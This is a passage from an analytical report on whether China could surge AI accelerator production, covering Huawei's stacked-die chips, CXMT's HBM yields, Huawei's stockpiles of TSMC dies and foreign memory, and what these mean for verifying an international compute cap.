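In LogicFolding, Huawei divides a circuit between two bonded dies, so that a signal can drop a few micrometres instead of crossing the chip. The connections between the dies must be very dense for this to work. Silicon Semiconductor's *Huawei outlines “τ Scaling” vision for the post Moore semiconductor era* gives Huawei's rule that the pitch of these connections should be less than three times that of the chip's top wiring layer. For a typical top-layer pitch of 720 nanometres, the limit is about 2.2 micrometres. The Kirin 9050 Pro, the first folded chip, has a bonding pitch of 1.5 micrometres and about 50 million connections.

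An outside measurement supports those numbers. Die photographs described in ITHome's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟 9050 Pro 裸片显微照首曝* show two stacked dies of 120.65 square millimetres each. At a pitch of 1.5 micrometres, that area has room for about 54 million connections.

He reports that, at equal performance, the graphics processor uses 58 percent less power than the one in the previous, flat Kirin, and the neural processor, which runs AI models, uses 66 percent less. These are Huawei's own measurements, and shorter wires explain only part of the savings. The energy of an operation is roughly proportional to the capacitance of the circuits multiplied by the square of the voltage. The neural processor's voltage fell from 0.85 to 0.55 volts, which by itself would cut energy use by 58 percent. Shorter wires and any other changes therefore cut the remaining energy use by about a fifth.

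Huawei could lower the voltage because it gave the neural processor more cores and ran them more slowly. A designer with enough silicon could do the same on a flat chip. At full speed, the folded neural processor does 2.4 times as much work as its predecessor, but He acknowledges that it then produces more heat per square millimetre. Data-centre accelerators usually run close to full speed, so this result matters more for the Ascend than the savings at equal performance.

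The advertised 55 percent gain in density is also less useful for a surge than it sounds, because Huawei counts the transistors in both layers but the area of only one. Counting the area of both dies halves its figure from 238 million transistors per square millimetre to 119 million, below the flat chip's 155 million. Folding therefore saves space in a phone but uses more wafer area per transistor.

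Part of the reason is that the lower die seems to use an older process. Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* reports that a teardown by the video channel Geekerwan found a computing die made on SMIC's N+3 process above an N+2 die that holds cache memory and input-output circuits. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed the processes. Vertical power and signal connections take up another 8 percent of the lower die's usable area. Cache runs cooler than computing circuits and tolerates defects better, so the Kirin is only weak evidence that Huawei can stack two layers of computing circuits.

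### Why large dies are harder to stack

Huawei does not plan to fold an Ascend AI chip into stacked layers until the Ascend 990, around 2030. Before then, it will practise on phone chips, which are small and run cool. According to TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper*, the company wants packages with three or more active layers over the next decade.

Yield is the main reason to start with small dies. When a factory bonds two whole wafers, it cannot choose which dies end up together, so a good die often lands on a bad one. At a 35 percent yield, both of the Ascend 950's 400-square-millimetre dies would work in only 12 percent of stacks. Two wafers would produce about 18 working stacks, even if bonding never failed. If the factory instead cut up the same wafers and tested each die, it would get 100 working dies, enough for 50 ordinary two-die packages. Epoch AI calculates that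 about 1 percent of stacks would work with 800-square-millimetre dies.

A factory can avoid this loss by testing dies first and bonding only good ones to good positions on a wafer. But He considers this method much less accurate than bonding whole wafers, because it developed from packaging equipment that places dies to within micrometres. Huawei therefore has to choose between wasting good dies and using fewer, coarser connections.

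Heat is also a bigger problem in larger, faster chips. A phone processor drawing 10 watts over 120 square millimetres produces about 0.08 watts of heat per square millimetre. An H100 package draws up to 700 watts and has a logic die of 814 square millimetres, so its heat density is about ten times as high. Stacking two such dies and running both at full speed would double that density, and heat from the die farther from the cooler would have to pass through the other die.

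Even the phone version has unsolved problems. UDN's *華為首款邏輯折疊晶片量產 麒麟9050系列晶體管密度增53%* reports that Huawei announced mass production in October 2026 but still named design tools, manufacturing variation, connections between layers and power use as challenges. *CMOS 2.0* (2025), a research paper on this kind of bonding, also lists design software and reliability as obstacles.

Accelerators can use bonding in simpler ways. The British company Graphcore bonded a layer of capacitors, which steady the power supply, to its AI processor. SemiAnalysis credits the change with a 40 percent higher clock speed at about the same power. Capacitors produce little heat, so Huawei might be able to use this method in an Ascend chip well before it can stack logic.

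### What 14 nm and 28 nm chips could deliver

A state short of 7 nm capacity could also make accelerators on its older production lines. *From LLM to Silicon* (2026), a paper on automated chip design, relates a chip's performance to its process node with a power law:

y = c × nᵏ

Here y is performance, n is the node's label in nanometres, and c and k are constants fitted to data. Nvidia's V100, A100 and H100 allow a rough check of the formula, because their logic dies are all about 820 square millimetres. The V100, made at 12 nm, performs 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and the 7 nm A100 performs 312 trillion, so k is about −1.7. For the 4 nm H100, the formula predicts 806 trillion, 18 percent below the actual 989 trillion.

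For 14 nm it gives 96 trillion, or 0.1 H100-equivalents, and for 28 nm it gives 30 trillion, or 0.03. Older accelerators fall in the same range. Baidu's first Kunlun chip, which Samsung made at 14 nm, was rated at 260 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 0.13 H100-equivalents. Google's first TPU, a 28 nm chip, reached 92 trillion, or 0.05, but it calculated in whole numbers and could only run models, not train them.

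Older processes partly make up for this with better yields. The next table assumes 0.1 fatal defects per square centimetre at 14 nm and 0.05 at 28 nm, which are guesses for well-established processes. All three columns are for 400-square-millimetre dies, and the last row also assumes that a fifth of packages fail.

| | SMIC N+3 | 14 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents per die | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
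| Yield | 35% | 67% | 82% |
| Working dies per wafer | 50 | 96 | 117 |
| H100-equivalents per wafer | 12.7 | 4.6 | 1.7 |
| Wafers for 10,000 H100-equivalents | 980 | 2,700 | 7,300 |

A 14 nm wafer would thus provide over a third as much compute as an N+3 wafer. It also needs fewer exposures, so the same scanners could process more wafers. Even at 28 nm, one large factory could make the logic for 10,000 H100-equivalents within a month. MIRI's decision to count 28 nm chips as advanced therefore looks reasonable under a strict compute cap.

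28 nm chips are impractical for a frontier training run. Such a run might need 670,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, which would take about 23 million two-die packages at 28 nm or 7 million at 14 nm. Each package would need memory, power and network links. If the V100 is a guide, a 14 nm chip would also use about 3.4 times as much electricity per operation as an H100.

### Wei Shaojun's 14 nm proposal

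Wei Shaojun, a Tsinghua University professor and vice-chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, believes a different design could overcome most of these penalties. In a speech on 25 November 2025, he proposed using hybrid bonding to join 14 nm logic directly to 18 nm DRAM. According to TrendForce, he described the supply chain as "fully home-grown".

The physical reasoning is sound. An ordinary accelerator exchanges data with its memory through the edges of the logic die. Doubling the length of each side quadruples the area for arithmetic but only doubles the total edge length, so it is hard to supply a large die with data fast enough. Memory bonded to the face of the die can connect across the whole area. The data also travels a much shorter distance, which saves energy.

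The full translation in Geopolitechs' *Top Chinese chip expert* describes only a technology and names no chip, although the headline of Li's original news report, *China's new 3D hybrid-bonded AI chip rivals Nvidia's 4nm class*, suggests a finished one. Wei claimed performance comparable to Nvidia's 4 nm chips, with 85 percent less energy use and 57 percent of the cost of "traditional architectures", which he did not identify.

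Tom's Hardware's *China's hybrid-bonded AI accelerators could rival Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs* gives figures of 120 trillion operations a second at about 60 watts, which are not in the translation. It calls the design strictly hypothetical and found no evidence that anyone had built one or could build one with technology available in China.

The speed claimed for Wei's design is plausible for 14 nm logic because it is close to that of the 12 nm V100. How its efficiency compares with an H100's depends on the number format, which Wei did not specify. His design would do 2 trillion operations a second per watt, while an H100 does 1.4 trillion in 16 bits and 2.8 trillion in 8 bits. At best, if Wei's figure is for 16 bits, his design would use about 30 percent less energy than an H100. A saving near 85 percent is possible only against a much older chip such as the V100, which uses five times as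 much power for about the same speed.

It would take 8 of Wei's chips to match one H100's throughput in 16-bit arithmetic, or 16 if his figure is for 8-bit. They would also have less memory, since a single layer of 18 nm DRAM covering an 800-square-millimetre die would hold very roughly 15 to 20 gigabytes, compared with the 910C's 128. A large model would have to be spread over many more chips, and sending data between them would use up some of the energy saved.

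The proposal is still worth watching because it doesn't need HBM, the Ascend's scarcest part. If it worked, a state could use 14 nm lines and ordinary memory plants to make more accelerators without taking HBM away from Ascend production.

### What could be ready within two years

Huawei's Ascend 950, already in production, uses small dies and low-precision arithmetic, so a surge could use both immediately. Packages with more silicon could follow in 2027 with the Ascend 960, if packaging plants can assemble them reliably.

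A new 14 nm accelerator would probably arrive only towards the end of a two-year surge. Engineers typically need more than a year to design and test a large chip, and production takes several more months. Reviving an existing 14 nm design would be faster. Wei's version would take longer, because it needs a new architecture, new software and a bonding process that works at high volume on large dies. LogicFolding for the Ascend is even further off, and a government that forced it into use early would lose most of its good dies in bonding.

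In the meantime, SMIC would gain more from making the same chip repeatedly and finding the causes of its defects than from moving to N+4. Raising the yield of the 950's dies from 35 to 58 percent would increase output per wafer by about two thirds, far more than the density gain from N+4. A new process would also probably lower yields at first.

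## Whether domestic memory can keep pace

If SMIC's yield rose, the extra dies would also need memory. CXMT makes ordinary DRAM in very large quantities, but in late 2026 it was only starting to make HBM good enough for Huawei's newer chips. How tightly memory would limit a surge depends on how soon CXMT can stack DRAM reliably, and on how much useful work a state could do with slower memory that is easier to make.

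### Why an accelerator needs fast memory

An accelerator needs less memory bandwidth when it does more work with each parameter it fetches. In 8-bit arithmetic, a parameter takes up one byte, and the chip uses it in one multiplication and one addition for every token (a word or part of a word). An Ascend 950DT can do 1,000 trillion operations a second but can read only 4 trillion bytes a second from memory, so it has to use each parameter it fetches on about 125 tokens to keep its circuits busy. The 950PR reads only 1.6 trillion bytes a second, so it needs about 310 tokens.

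Reading a prompt easily meets that condition, because the chip handles thousands of tokens together. Writing an answer meets it less easily, because each new token depends on the one before, so the chip produces only one at a time for each user. Users served in one batch can share each read of the parameters, but the chip must also read a separate record of each conversation. For a model with 100 gigabytes of parameters, one pass takes at least 25 milliseconds on a 950DT and 63 on a 950PR, however fast the chip does arithmetic.

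Test results show how much memory bandwidth matters. DeepSeek found that a 950DT runs models at 30 to 40 percent of the speed of Nvidia's B200, according to 聯合新聞網's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年* (2026). That result falls between the 950DT's 8-bit arithmetic speed, which is only about 22 percent of the B200's, and its memory bandwidth, which is half the B200's.

### How memory makers build a stack

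HBM is fast because each stack has many data lines. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* gives the standard figures for HBM3E as 1,024 data lines per stack, each carrying up to 9.6 billion bits a second, for a total of about 1.2 terabytes a second. An ordinary DDR5 server module has 64 data lines. Matching the bandwidth of one HBM3E stack would take 19 of the fastest DDR5 modules that CXMT's chips allow.

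Making a stack takes several steps beyond ordinary DRAM production:

1. The memory maker etches deep holes into each DRAM wafer and fills them with copper. These through-silicon vias carry signals and power up and down the stack.
2. It glues the wafer to a carrier and grinds the back until the silicon is about 50 micrometres thick, thinner than most human hair.
3. It tests the dies, cuts them apart and discards the bad ones.
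4. It places 8 or 12 good dies on a base die and joins them with tiny balls of solder.
5. It fills the gaps with resin and tests the finished stack.

Thin dies warp and crack under heat and pressure, and a single bad joint can ruin the whole stack. If each layer succeeds with probability p, a stack of n layers works with probability pⁿ.

| Success rate per layer | 8 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
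| 99% | 92% | 89% |
| 97% | 78% | 69% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% |
| 90% | 43% | 28% |

Taller stacks are a problem even for SK Hynix, the market leader. It told investors in late 2026 that it could get more stacks from the same capacity by lowering the stack height, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026).

### CXMT's yields

Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate that 35 percent of CXMT's dies for eight-layer HBM3 work and that 70 percent of stacks survive assembly, so about a quarter of the dies end up in a working stack. By these estimates, 65 of every 100 dies fail before stacking and about 10 more are lost during it, although the paper calls stacking the main obstacle. HBM dies are larger than ordinary DRAM dies and have to meet stricter requirements, so more of them fail.

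A 70 percent assembly yield over eight layers means about 95.6 percent of layers succeed. At that rate, 59 percent of twelve-layer stacks would work, and the overall yield would fall to about 20 percent.

Later reports on HBM3E, the next generation, give similar numbers. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. In October 2026, Reuters (via The Standard) put the yield at 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. CXMT planned to begin limited production within two months. One of Reuters' sources said the memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E. Alibaba's chip unit and Cambricon are testing it and could put it in commercial products in 2027.

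CXMT's yield is low partly because it has little experience making HBM. If its yield matched SK Hynix's, it would get almost three times as many stacks from the same wafers. But SK Hynix has made HBM for over a decade, and CXMT would have to learn much faster to close the gap within a two-year surge.

### XMC and Huawei's own brands

XMC, the other Chinese firm with a known HBM project, has been building a 3,000-wafer-per-month line since early 2024, but Tom's Hardware found no confirmed production. Without XMC, Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese-made HBM in 2026 would fall by nearly 30,000.

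Huawei designs its own memory, called HiBL 1.0 in the 950PR and HiZQ 2.0 in the 950DT, but it has no memory factory and does not disclose who makes the chips. CXMT is the obvious candidate, but Huawei could also be using foreign dies, so the brand names are not evidence of domestic production.

A more ambitious Huawei design is on the draft programme of a chip conference in February 2027. unwire.hk's *華為自研 HBM 登 ISSCC 2027 昇騰 960DT 標稱頻寬高於 B300* (2026) describes an interface with 4,096 data lines, twice as many as HBM4, and five layers joined by hybrid bonding of whole wafers. Yield would be a serious problem, as it is with stacked logic. If 80 percent of the dies on each wafer worked, only about a third of stacks would have five working layers, though spare memory cells could make some of the others usable. Huawei has not published a yield or named a manufacturer.

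### Checking the forecast for 2026

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis forecast that Chinese HBM would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026. They assumed that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks. They thought 5 million or more 910Cs would be possible with unlimited memory, but that many chips would need over 40 million stacks. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips is weak support for the forecast because it relies on SemiAnalysis's wafer estimates and counts a chip with a quarter less memory than the 910C.

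Events in 2026 suggest that both numbers were too high. Making 240,000 950DTs takes about 1.2 million working stacks, allowing for packages that fail in assembly. Given Epoch AI's five-month lag, CXMT had to start making that memory by the end of July. But in June Wang and colleagues believed CXMT was still struggling to stabilise its supply of eight-layer HBM3. In November Tom's Hardware wrote that no Chinese manufacturer could yet produce HBM in volume, and described CXMT's HBM3 deliveries to Huawei as samples.

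The 950DT's specifications raise another doubt. Its four memory stacks provide 4 terabytes a second in total, so each must deliver 1 terabyte a second. Standard HBM3 reaches only about 0.82, and CXMT's HBM3E reportedly performs more like HBM3. Huawei may have avoided this limit with a custom interface. Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT to abandon the standard design to get past the limit.

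Deliveries of the 950DT are harder to interpret. Huawei deployed the chip on its own cloud in August, earlier than planned, so someone was making suitable memory by then. But 聯合新聞網 reports that the large training systems built from it were still being tested, with volume supply due around the end of the year, and that some new customers would wait until the second half of 2027. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) calls a cluster that opened in mid-November the first built on the chip. The cluster cost 1 billion yuan, which would buy at most 4,000 cards at the September price of 250,000 yuan each. Long waits also reflect high demand, particularly after new US export controls in November, and Huawei could have finished many chips but not yet delivered them.

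Huawei probably made well under 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM in 2026. Even if it made none, Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's total output would fall by only about 14 percent, because most of that output uses other memory. For a surge, the delay in domestic HBM production matters more than the missing chips, because a state that began a surge at the end of 2026 would have a memory maker still learning to produce HBM rather than one already starting 30,000 HBM wafers a month at a stable yield.

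### Smuggled memory and higher prices

Huawei's next flagship chip seems to need foreign memory too. Stan (2026), in *HBM smuggling*, relays a report that Huawei has told customers the Ascend 960DT will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix HBM, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. The chip's published specifications are consistent with the report. Eight twelve-layer HBM3E stacks running at nearly their top speed would provide its 288 gigabytes of capacity and 9.6 terabytes a second of bandwidth, and CXMT is not known to make such stacks in any quantity.

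US rules restrict packages based on their processors, so smugglers have foreign HBM attached to nearly useless processors. They ship the packages to Hong Kong and carry them into mainland China, where workshops melt the solder and remove the memory. Many stacks crack or warp on the way. The report, which relies on anonymous dealers, shows that the route exists but gives no volumes.

A broker in Shenzhen said that an HBM3E unit costs about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. Eight would add $32,000 to the cost of a 960DT. Epoch AI estimates the volume of smuggled memory by dividing distributors' revenue by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte, or $360 to $540 per stack. At $4,000 per stack, the same revenue would represent roughly a tenth as much memory.

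By September 2026, Huawei had raised the price of a 950DT card by 20 to 50 percent in two months, to over 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), according to Mint's *Chinas AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*. A 950PR cost just over 80,000 yuan. The two chips share a logic die, so scarce HBM probably explains much of the price difference.

Smuggling would be an unreliable way to supplement domestic memory in a breakout. Other governments would have a much stronger reason to close the loophole, and the world's HBM makers already have more orders than they can fill.

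### Slower memory as a substitute

Huawei's main way around the shortage is to use less HBM. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses something close to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM in phones and laptops. Huawei calls the memory HBM, but in a purported photograph of the chip, the memory modules are too far from the logic dies to be HBM. LPDDR could also supply the chip's bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second. At the speed of CXMT's fastest LPDDR, that would take about 1,200 data lines, which a designer could spread over many ordinary memory packages.

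An operator can use such a chip to read prompts and pair it with HBM chips that write the answers. It should also be usable for pre-training, in which a model learns from a fixed body of text, because each parameter the chip fetches serves a large batch of tokens. Reinforcement learning suffers more, because so much of it is generation. If generation is limited by bandwidth and the rest of the work is not, the slowdown from replacing 950DTs with 950PRs is:

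slowdown = (1 − g) + 2.5 × g

Here g is the share of time that 950DTs would spend generating. If g is 60 percent, the same training would take 1.9 times as long, or need nearly twice as many chips to finish in the same time. A company competing with OpenAI might reject slower memory for that reason, as Patel and colleagues do, but a state with no other memory could accept the extra time or chips.

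In return, the state would get very large quantities of memory. Suppose a wafer of ordinary DRAM provides about 1,500 gigabytes of usable memory. Memory for the 750,000 Huawei 950PR chips planned for 2026 would then take about 6,700 wafers a month, or 2 percent of the 350,000 that Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to be processing by the end of the year. Even the lowest estimate of China's logic capacity, 20,000 wafers a month, would be enough for 6 million two-die packages a year before assembly losses. Giving each package 128 gigabytes of LPDDR would take about 43,000 DRAM wafers a month, or an eighth of CXMT's capacity.

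Phone and server makers would have to give up that memory, and DRAM is already in short supply. CXMT's average price rose 57 percent in the first quarter of 2026, which helps explain why the 950PR's price rose by a third during the year even though it doesn't use scarce HBM. But a government could order CXMT to supply Huawei first. With this design, logic dies or packaging would run short before memory.

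### Future supply from ordinary DRAM lines

Supplying HBM for the same 6 million packages would be much harder. Wang and colleagues estimate that a wafer of ordinary DRAM provides over three times as much memory as a wafer of HBM, so an HBM wafer would yield at most 500 gigabytes. At 96 gigabytes per package, CXMT would need at least 96,000 HBM wafers a month. SemiAnalysis does not expect it to reach that level until the end of 2028.

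CXMT can get there only by building HBM lines or converting ordinary ones. Its total capacity is growing quickly, and Morgan Stanley expects it to reach about 500,000 wafers a month by 2028, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026). A Shanghai plant for stacking and packaging HBM is due by the end of 2026. Tom's Hardware puts its capacity at about 30,000 units a month. If those units are wafers, the plant could handle all the HBM that SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to be making by then, but if they are finished stacks, it could supply HBM for only about 90,000 950DTs a year.

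CXMT now has little commercial reason to expand HBM production quickly. Ordinary DRAM earns it more per wafer, and the prospectus for its July 2026 share sale lists no HBM project. Wang and colleagues expect government pressure to raise HBM's share of CXMT's wafers anyway, from about 2 percent at the end of 2025 to 20 percent at the end of 2028. In an emergency, Beijing could order a larger share, but the new lines would still need equipment and months of production experience before their yields improved.

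## Stockpiles of foreign dies and memory as a bridge

In 2024 and 2025 Huawei could build its Ascend accelerators mostly from stockpiled foreign parts. Analysts estimate that it had about 2.9 million logic dies made by TSMC, and that Chinese firms had collected about 13 million foreign HBM stacks, mostly from Samsung. With these parts Huawei could sell hundreds of thousands of Ascends a year while SMIC and CXMT were still learning to make their own. A state that planned to leave a compute agreement could prepare in the same way.

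### The Sophgo affair

Huawei got around the 2020 ban on using TSMC with the help of Sophgo, a small Chinese chip designer. TechSpot, citing Reuters' sources, reports that Huawei gave Sophgo its chip design and that Sophgo passed it to TSMC as its own. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo when it found that the die was from Huawei's Ascend 910 series. TSMC told the US government in October 2024, according to NTD's *US Blacklists Companies, Tightens Export Rules to Prevent Diversion of Chips* (2025). In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Sophgo on its Entity List (Freifeld, *US blacklists company that ordered TSMC chip found in Huawei processor*, 2025). Companies on the list need a licence to receive US goods or technology, and the department usually refuses to grant one.

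Nobody has published an official count of the dies. Patel and colleagues estimate more than 2.9 million. Chip policy researcher Lennart Heim estimated that nearly 3 million dies matched Sophgo's order and probably reached Huawei, according to BusinessWorld's *TSMC could face $1 billion or more fine from US probe*. Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that TSMC made more than 2 million and that Huawei now has all of them, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

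The purchase price fits the higher estimates. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) puts it at about $500 million. BusinessWorld's sources said TSMC could be fined $1 billion or more because the rules allow fines of up to twice the value of the transactions. That also implies a purchase of at least $500 million. For 2.9 million dies, $500 million is about $170 each. If 48 of the 80 dies on a wafer worked, a wafer cost about $8,300, which is close to the prices usually reported for TSMC's 7 nm process.

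TechInsights took apart several samples of the Ascend 910C and found TSMC dies and Korean memory, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). GMX's *Huawei ‘powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung, TSMC’* reports that the memory was HBM2E, an older generation, from both Samsung and SK Hynix. By April 2025 the US government, TechInsights and others had examined both 910Bs and 910Cs, and Patel and colleagues write that every one contained TSMC dies. If SMIC had supplied half of all Ascends, five chips picked at random would all have TSMC dies only about 3 percent of the time. But chips bought together may come from the same batch, so teardowns are much better evidence of where the parts came from than of how many each supplier provided.

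### The rush for memory

Chinese buyers had months of warning before the United States restricted HBM, because the plan leaked to Bloomberg in August 2024, according to CSIS. Washington announced the controls on 2 December and gave exporters until the end of the month to comply. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung directly supplied China with 11.4 million stacks, 7 million of them between the announcement and the deadline. Other suppliers and routes brought the total to 13 million. Samsung was keen to sell because it had largely failed to win orders from Western accelerator makers.

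Samsung could not have made 7 million HBM stacks in a month. At 16 gigabytes each, the stacks hold 112 million gigabytes. If an HBM wafer provides at most 500 gigabytes, making them took more than 220,000 wafers. HBM takes months to make, so Samsung must have already had most of the stacks in storage, unless the estimate of 7 million is too high.

Other evidence supports a large stockpile but not the exact number. Industry sources told CSIS that Huawei had enough HBM for at least a year of production, mostly from Samsung and possibly bought through shell companies. The Korean companies say they stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 controls, according to Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*. This is compatible with Patel and colleagues' account that other Chinese customers bought the memory and passed it on.

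Huawei's sales also give a rough minimum for its supply of foreign memory. The 805,000 Ascend accelerators that Patel and colleagues count for 2025 contained about 5.8 million HBM stacks, and Huawei would have used 7.3 million if a fifth of the packages failed in assembly. CXMT was making very little HBM at the time, so nearly all of these stacks must have come from abroad, though some were smuggled in after the controls.

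### How many accelerators the parts could make

A 910C needs two dies and eight memory stacks. The table shows how many 910Cs each stock could supply, first assuming no assembly losses and then using two estimates of how many packages survive assembly.

| | TSMC dies | Foreign HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | 2.9 million | 13 million |
| 910Cs before losses | 1.45 million | 1.6 million |
| If 80% survive (Epoch AI) | 1.16 million | 1.3 million |
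| If 75% survive (CSIS) | 1.09 million | 1.2 million |

Huawei also used the parts for the 910B, which has one die and four stacks. Both chips need four stacks per die, so the mix of products does not affect which part runs out first.

At about 0.79 H100-equivalents each, 1.16 million 910Cs would provide roughly 920,000. That is slightly more than Epoch AI expects from Huawei in all of 2026. But Huawei had to share the memory with other Chinese chip designers. Epoch AI assumes that it got 80 percent, which would make memory scarcer than dies, and calculates what was left at the start of 2026:

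1. Huawei received 10.4 million of the 13 million stacks.
2. In late 2024 and 2025 it produced 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, which contain about 6.1 million stacks.
3. A fifth of packages failed, so production used up 7.6 million stacks.
4. The remaining 2.8 million stacks were enough to assemble 350,000 910Cs, of which 280,000 would work.

Epoch AI also thinks that smuggled memory went into some of the 910Cs made in 2025. This would have saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 chips, which brings Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 to 430,000 910Cs.

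The remainder is the difference between two large and uncertain numbers, so modest changes in the assumptions alter it greatly. The table leaves out smuggled memory.

| Assumption | Stacks left for 2026 | Working 910Cs |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's figures | 2.8 million | 280,000 |
| Huawei got 90% of the stacks | 4.1 million | 410,000 |
| Huawei got 70% | 1.5 million | 150,000 |
| 75% of packages survive | 2.3 million | 215,000 |
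| The stacks also supplied every Ascend made in 2024 | 0.6 million | under 60,000 |

The last row uses production figures from Patel and colleagues, who count 507,000 Ascends in 2024. In every case most of the memory was gone by the end of 2025, and in Epoch AI's model the rest runs out in 2026. A surge that began at the end of 2026 could therefore draw little memory from this stockpile.

The TSMC dies were running out too. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected them to last at most another nine months. If Huawei had used only TSMC dies in 2024 and 2025, it would have had about 440,000 left, but the 430,000 more 910Cs that Epoch AI estimates for 2026 would take almost 1.1 million. If that estimate is right, SMIC must have made at least 600,000 dies of the old design.

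SMIC may have made many more dies. Patel and colleagues expected it to produce enough in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but they didn't expect there to be enough memory to turn them all into accelerators. On their figures, Huawei would have entered 2026 with nearly 3 million spare dies. Their forecast for SMIC was probably too high, because China seems to have produced few advanced wafers. But even a smaller stockpile of Chinese-made dies would make additional HBM valuable, because packaging plants could use it immediately.

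### What stored parts add to a surge

Stockpiled dies and memory let a state skip the slowest steps in production, which account for most of the eight months SMIC needs to make an Ascend. A state with both in storage could start assembly immediately, and its monthly output of accelerators would depend on its packaging plants. Huawei made about 54,000 910Cs a month in 2025. At that rate, making 280,000 would take just over five months.

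A stockpile can also replace a large amount of factory output. According to CSIS, SMIC was processing about 20,000 7 nm wafers a month in early 2025, with around 16 fully working Ascend dies on each. SMIC would have needed 180,000 wafers to make 2.9 million dies, which would have taken nine months if it made no phone chips. The 13 million HBM stacks were more than six times the 2 million that Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make in 2026.

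Huawei's stockpile of foreign dies lasted until SMIC could replace them, but its stockpile of foreign memory didn't last until CXMT could do the same. By early 2026, SMIC was making dies for the Ascend 950PR in volume. But according to Epoch AI, CXMT was still making too little high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for hundreds of thousands of Ascend chips. This is probably why Huawei gave the 950PR slower memory.

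Relying on imported parts may also have delayed domestic ones. CSIS points out that engineers improve yields by making chips and studying the results, so SMIC lost practice on large dies whenever Huawei used one from TSMC. The loss was probably modest, because SMIC was making phone processors on the same process. Foreign memory may have done more harm, because it let Huawei put off depending on CXMT until 2026.

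### Parts that have to fit together

A state can't use stockpiled parts in every accelerator. The HBM2E in Huawei's stockpile came in 16-gigabyte stacks, each of which provides about 0.4 terabytes a second in a 910C. The smaller version of the 950DT has room for four stacks, and each must hold 24 gigabytes and deliver about 1 terabyte a second. Even if Huawei could connect HBM2E to the chip, four stacks would provide only 64 gigabytes and 1.6 terabytes a second, which would match the bandwidth of the cheaper 950PR but give it half the memory. Epoch AI therefore assumes that the old stacks go into the 910C and that the 950DT uses only Chinese-made HBM or smuggled HBM3 and HBM3E.

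Once the TSMC dies were gone, Huawei could use its remaining HBM2E only by having SMIC make more of the older 665-square-millimetre dies, which provide less than half as much compute per wafer as the 950's smaller dies. Huawei could design a new chip that combines small dies with HBM2E, but designing and testing it would take more than a year, and the memory might run out by then.

Dies last for years in dry nitrogen, and chip companies routinely store them that way, for instance when a foundry is about to retire the process that made them. But they soon lose value in a commercial race. The 920,000 H100-equivalents in the TSMC dies would have been enough for a frontier training run in early 2026, which by a rough projection needed about 670,000. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, the same dies would provide only a third of the compute needed for a frontier run a year later.

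Stored dies could become more useful over time under a compute cap, because better training methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. If the cap held other countries' training runs at a fixed size, the owner of a hidden stock of old dies could train more capable models each year without adding chips.

A state can use its stockpiled dies and memory only once, however well it matches and stores them. The accelerators it assembles from them will run for several years, but when the stockpile runs out, accelerator production will fall back to what its own factories can support.

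### Hoarding before a compute cap

The HBM controls show how much a buyer can stockpile when it knows a restriction is coming. In 2024 Chinese companies had about four months between the leak about the controls and the deadline. CSIS argues that the US lost the element of surprise by debating the controls before imposing them. Governments negotiating a compute cap would probably take much longer, and would have to discuss its terms with the country most likely to stockpile.

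Chinese companies have also stockpiled chipmaking equipment, a strategy that one of CSIS's sources described as "buy everything you can, while you can". Patel and colleagues write that Japan and the Netherlands often adopt new US equipment controls six months late or not at all, and that Chinese buyers use the delay to order years' worth of machines. CXMT stockpiled equipment in 2024 because it expected the United States to blacklist it, which did not happen.

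Negotiators could weaken the incentive to stockpile by freezing trade in dies, HBM and equipment as soon as talks began. They could also count parts acquired since some earlier date against each member's allowance. Foreign suppliers could enforce an export freeze by themselves, though they would give up sales that Samsung was evidently eager to make. Neither measure would limit a country's own production unless its government cooperated.

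A member state could also build up a die bank after a cap took effect. If SMIC made 12 million working Ascend 950 dies a year and stored one in twenty, a year's production would add 600,000 dies to the bank, enough for about 240,000 working accelerators or 120,000 H100-equivalents. The state would still need memory, but the 950 can use a type similar to phone memory, which no inspector would find suspicious.

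Loose parts are far harder to find than installed accelerators. The 2.9 million TSMC dies take up about 1.5 cubic metres, and the 13 million memory stacks about 1 cubic metre. In protective trays, all of them would probably fit in a shipping container. Huawei's CloudMatrix system spreads 384 accelerators over 16 racks, so the 1.16 million 910Cs these parts could make would fill about 48,000 racks. Those racks would need large buildings, cooling equipment and a lot of electricity, which inspectors could look for. Stored parts use no power, and enough for 10,000 H100-equivalents would take up less than a cubic metre in their trays.

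### Declarations and sales records

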